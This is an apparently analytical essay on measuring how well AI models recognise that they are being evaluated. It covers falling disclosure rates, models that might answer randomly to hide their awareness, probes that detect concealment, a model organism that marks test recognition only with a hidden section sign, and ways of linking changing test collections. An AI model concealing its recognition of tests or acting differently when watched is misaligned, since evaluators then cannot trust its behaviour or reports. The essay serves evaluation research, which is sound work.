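Recognition and disclosure can move in opposite directions. In AISI's tests, as hugobowne reports, Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, but disclosed that it thought it was being evaluated in 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. A trend fitted to disclosures would show awareness falling by more than three quarters between the two models, even though identification rose. The fall may not be deliberate, since a model may just write down less of its reasoning.

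If a model discloses only part of what it recognises, then

observed rate = recognition rate × share disclosed

If models disclosed a constant share of the cases they recognize, the measured growth rate would be unaffected, as it is by a constant error in METR's human times. A share that falls as models improve would lower the measured growth rate. For example, if recognition grows by 10% in a year while the share disclosed falls by half, the observed rate of recognition falls by 45%.

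Direct questions avoid this problem only if the model answers honestly. A model that knew the right answers and deliberately gave wrong ones would have an AUROC below 0.5, but a below-chance score can also have other causes. Rewording SAD's questions reduced one Gemma model's accuracy from 57.5% to 33.8%, well below chance, probably because the model relied on the original format, not because it was deceptive. A model trying to hide its awareness could also answer at random, and would then look unaware.

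Internal signals are harder to hide. Probes that Nayan and colleagues trained on the original questions kept an AUROC of at least 0.98 on the reworded ones. This suggests that probes could detect concealment, but a score of 0.98 leaves little room to record progress, and outsiders cannot probe the closed models they most want to test. Researchers also need cases where they already know whether the model recognises a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* describes a model built to include a section sign (§) in its response when it recognises a test, but never mention the test in words. Evaluators could check whether their tools detect this awareness without relying on the sign. A tool that works on this model might still fail on one that learned to hide its awareness by itself.

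### Tests that change with the models

Evaluators try to make their tests less recognisable as models get better at recognising them, so the score depends on both the models' ability and the tests' realism. If models' ability rises by 0.5 units of d′ a year and more realistic tests lower the score by 0.4 a year, the published score rises by 0.1 a year.

Claude Opus 4.8 shows how much depends on the test. In AISI's paired comparisons, it distinguished real transcripts from synthetic reproductions 78% of the time, a d′ of 1.09. On the ordinary audits of Ahlqvist and colleagues, its accuracy was 98%, a d′ of 2.90. By contrast, AISI's result for the newer Mythos 5 was only 0.31 above its result for Opus 4.8. Refining the audits also moved d′ by more than that for every model:

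| Model | d′ on ordinary audits | d′ on refined audits | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 1.53 | 1.05 | 0.48 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.81 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.90 | 2.09 | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3.29 | 2.20 | 1.09 |

When exam boards change a test, they have some people take both the old and the new version. Evaluators could do the same with models. If a model scores 1.5 on the old collection and 0.8 on the new one, they would add 0.7 to every new score. This is correct only if the new collection is harder by the same amount for every model. In the table, the reduction differs from the average by about 0.3 in either direction, as much as AISI's two models differed. Using several models to link each new version to the previous one would reduce the error, but companies withdraw old models, and errors accumulate with every new version.

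Part of the variation comes from having the tested model criticise its own test. GPT-5.5 took the audit's purpose into account in about 9% of its critiques, compared with 49% for Opus 4.8. GPT-5.5's audits became more realistic partly by drifting away from what they were meant to test, and their score for following instructions fell from 0.88 to 0.73. Using one fixed critic would be better for measuring a trend.

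The alternative is to keep a collection unchanged for years. It would have to stay private so that models cannot memorise it. It would also become dated, because real use changes and old conversations may start to look artificial. Evaluators would therefore need two collections, a fixed one to measure growth and a current one to judge whether today's tests are convincing. This is possible, but the fixed collection would be hard to fund because it would take two or three years to produce its first usable growth rate.

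### Verdicts

| Property | Best argument in favour | Best argument against | Verdict | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit anchored in human time | People can do the same detective work from documents | Self-knowledge has no human equivalent | Possible for part of situational awareness; building effort is a better candidate for recognising tests | Inference, using METR's method and the results of Ahlqvist and colleagues |
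| Headroom | d′ has no maximum, and AI can produce subtler tests | A test identical to real use measures nothing | Achievable for recognising tests, with planted clues | d′ is standard theory; its use here is a derivation |
| Smooth success curve | Realism rises gradually with compute | Measures of awareness barely correlate, and rewording affects models differently | Unproven; probably one curve for each separate ability | Published results that conflict |
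| Doubling time | d′ has a true zero | Too few generations on fixed items, and the ratio depends on the assumed curve | Unlikely soon; a yearly gain on a fixed collection is realistic | Derivation with invented error sizes |
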